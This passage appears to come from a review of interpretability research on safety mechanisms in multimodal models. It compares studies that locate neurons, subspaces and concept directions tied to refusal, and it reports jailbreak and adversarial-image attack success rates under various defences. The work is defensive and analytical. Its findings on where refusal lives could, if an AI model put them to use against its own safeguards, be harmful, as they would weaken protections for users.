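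These results are compatible with the pruning study's because SNIP and Wanda scored weights by their contribution to refusals, while the pruning study looked for weights that produce harmful text. A model could have one compact mechanism for harmful text and many scattered ones for refusing.

### Neurons shared by text, image and audio

Yu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *SafeNexus*, searched for safety neurons in models that accept text, images and audio. Here, a neuron is one unit in a feed-forward step. They scored each neuron by its average activation times the length of the vector it adds to the hidden state, and kept the top 3% in each layer. They did this once with 472 harmful requests and once with 1,000 harmless ones, and discarded neurons that appeared in both lists. After repeating the procedure for each modality, they took the neurons that all three searches had found:

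$$US = BS^{\text{text}} \cap BS^{\text{image}} \cap BS^{\text{audio}} .$$

They describe the overlap between the three sets as partial. To test whether the shared neurons matter, they switched them off and measured how often harmful requests succeeded. On LinguaSafetyBench, which pairs images with text, we can compare the effect of the shared neurons with that of the full image set:

| Neurons switched off | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | VITA-1.5 |
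|---|---|---|
| None | 29.7% | 33.7% |
| Full image set | 59.1% | 51.4% |
| Shared by all three modalities | 52.1% | 50.5% |
| Random, same number as shared | 30.7% | 34.5% |

The shared neurons account for 22.4 of the 29.4 points in Qwen and 16.8 of the 17.7 in VITA, so most of the image neurons' effect comes from neurons that the other two searches also found. Accuracy on OmniBench, a general test, hardly changed.

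However, the search had a serious confound. Yu and colleagues added an instruction to only the harmful requests, saying that the request was harmful and the model should refuse. The image and audio requests also came with text, so all three searches could have found neurons that respond to the same written instruction. Yu and colleagues say they wanted neurons involved in the safety response, not ones that merely encode harmful content. The masking results suggest that each model uses some of the same refusal mechanism across modalities, but the search was not designed to find harmfulness.

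Yu and colleagues also built a defence by fine-tuning only the shared neurons, which lowered Qwen's average attack success rate on Omni-SafetyBench from 29.1% to 4.6%. Fine-tuning the same number of random neurons lowered it to 21.0%, so some of the improvement did not depend on which neurons were trained. A defence can therefore lower the attack success rate without having found a separate safety mechanism.

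### Separate subspaces for images and text

Fu, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models via Causal Discovery*, took the opposite approach and gave each modality its own subspace. Their method, CARE, collects feed-forward activations from middle layers at the image and text tokens that a relevance score ranks highest. For each modality, it then computes covariance matrices for malicious and benign inputs, $C_m$ and $C_b$, and solves

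$$C_m u = \lambda\, C_b u .$$

When $\lambda$ is large, malicious inputs vary much more than benign ones along the direction $u$. CARE keeps the top 256 directions for each modality, suppresses the part of an activation that lies along them, and combines the two corrected activations in a weighted average.

CARE first subtracts each group's own average, so it would not detect harm that shifted every malicious activation by the same amount. A difference in means would detect that shift. CARE's 256 directions therefore do not contradict Shah and colleagues' single dominant direction.

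Fu and colleagues tested each subspace's contribution by leaving it out. The table shows attack success rates for Qwen2.5-VL. The last two columns are for images altered with adversarial noise to make the model produce toxic text or comply with harmful requests.

| Correction | JailbreakV | MM-SafetyBench | Noise, toxic text | Noise, harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0% | 36.3% | 61.1% | 73.2% |
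| Both subspaces | 6.6% | 8.7% | 4.6% | 10.7% |
| Visual only | 14.3% | 17.5% | 15.5% | 27.5% |
| Textual only | 10.7% | 26.7% | 46.1% | 30.2% |
| Random directions | 22.3% | 36.1% | 64.4% | 73.1% |

If the two subspaces were identical, averaging their corrections would give the same result as using either one alone. The large differences in the table imply that the searches found different directions for images and text. This could be due to how the subspaces were built, even if the model represents harm the same way in both modalities. The malicious images used to build the visual subspace included adversarial noise and pictures of written instructions, while the benign ones were ordinary photographs, so the visual directions may capture noise and lettering. For the textual subspace, Fu and colleagues sorted inputs by whether the model's response was harmful, which mixes harmfulness with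 the failure to refuse.

### Concepts sorted by another model

*Dictionary-Aligned Concept Control for Safeguarding Multimodal LLMs* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method, DACO, that starts with about 15,000 concepts from WordNet, a database of English words. For each concept, DACO retrieves photographs and captions that match the concept well and others that match it poorly. The concept's direction is the difference between the average hidden states of the two groups. A stronger VLM then rates every concept as desirable or undesirable.

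DACO also uses these directions as the starting point for training an SAE. It labels an SAE feature undesirable if the feature points in nearly the same direction as the average of the top-ranked undesirable concepts, and labels desirable features in the same way. During use, it switches off the undesirable features and strengthens the desirable ones. Because the SAE started from the concept directions, any match between them and its features is partly built in and does not count as agreement between two independent searches.

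Luo and colleagues also checked whether concepts with similar ratings lie close together. For the 5% of concepts rated most desirable, the nearest neighbour was also in that group 91.8% of the time, compared with about 5% for random neighbours. But the concept directions also cluster by meaning, with foods near foods and clothes near clothes. A rating model would probably give "taco" and "omelet" similar scores, so clusters of related topics could produce this result even if the hidden states had no separate signal for desirability.

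For one jailbreak prompt, the concepts closest to the most active features included "criminal record", "trial", "franchise" and "capitalization". These are mostly topics, and the rating model determines which ones are undesirable. DACO raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's safety score on JailbreakV from 0.543 to 0.841. The score was 0.822 when SAE training did not start from the concept directions, so most of the gain did not depend on that starting point.

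### Moving a safety direction between models

*Do Models Share Safety Representations?* (Poppi, Cappelletti et al., 2026) tests agreement between models by computing a safety direction in a language model and using it to steer an image generator. The paper uses 1,000 pairs of safe and unsafe prompts that describe nearly the same scene, such as a man lying on a pavement and a bloodied corpse lying there. The source direction, $v_s$, is the average difference between the language model's representations of the safe and unsafe prompts.

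The two models have different hidden states, so the direction needs translating. Poppi and colleagues ran 27,000 harmless texts through the language model and through the text encoder of the image generator, and centred the results to get the matrices $H_s$ and $H_t$. They then fitted a map from one to the other. The ridge version is the matrix that minimises

$$\|W H_s - H_t\|_F^2 + \lambda \|W\|_F^2 ,$$

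and the translated direction is $W v_s$, rescaled to suit the target. A second version allows only rotations and reflections, as far as the two dimensions permit, and so assumes that the models share angles and relative distances. The third is a small neural network, which they found no better than the linear maps.

The table shows results for two generators with Llama-3.1-8B as the source. The native direction comes from unsafe prompts in the target's own text encoder. "Match" is the CLIP similarity between harmless prompts and the images generated from them.

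| Steering | Flux1-Schnell: unsafe images | Match | Z-Image-Turbo: unsafe images | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7% | 0.319 | 30.4% | 0.319 |
| Native direction | 8.5% | 0.306 | 9.1% | 0.288 |
| Random direction | 28.1% | 0.313 | 17.1% | 0.274 |
| Llama, ridge map | 11.0% | 0.306 | 10.5% | 0.287 |
| Llama, rotation map | 3.8% | 0.308 | 0.2% | 0.249 |

With the ridge map, the translated direction performed almost as well as the native one and reduced image quality by about the same amount. Directions from Mistral and Qwen3.5 also transferred. A fall in unsafe images is not enough by itself to show success. On Z-Image-Turbo, a random direction nearly halved the rate of unsafe images by spoiling the images, and the rotation map produced a very low rate but the worst match to the prompts.

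The method assumes that a map fitted on harmless text also holds for the difference between safe and unsafe text. In the ridge formula, if the harmless texts do not vary along some direction $q$ in the source, then $H_s^\top q = 0$ and $Wq = 0$, so the map removes that part of the safety direction. The rotation map need not discard $q$, but the harmless texts do not determine where it should go. The ridge map can therefore transfer only features that also vary in harmless text, such as bodies, clothing and injuries.

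Poppi and colleagues used the same procedure to remove public figures such as Taylor Swift and brands such as Adidas from images. The map therefore seems to carry many kinds of content from one model to another, which makes the result less specific to harm. Their measure of safety also depends on content, since it uses detectors for nudity and other inappropriate imagery. Both the source and target models process text, so the experiment does not test whether harm in a photograph has the same representation as harm in words.

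Poppi and colleagues also computed a separate direction for each of six categories, including violence, sexual content and hate. When they used the benchmark's labels to choose the direction for each prompt, Flux1-Schnell produced fewer unsafe images than with the single average direction, and its images matched harmless prompts about as well. Each category therefore has a specific part that transfers along with whatever the categories share.
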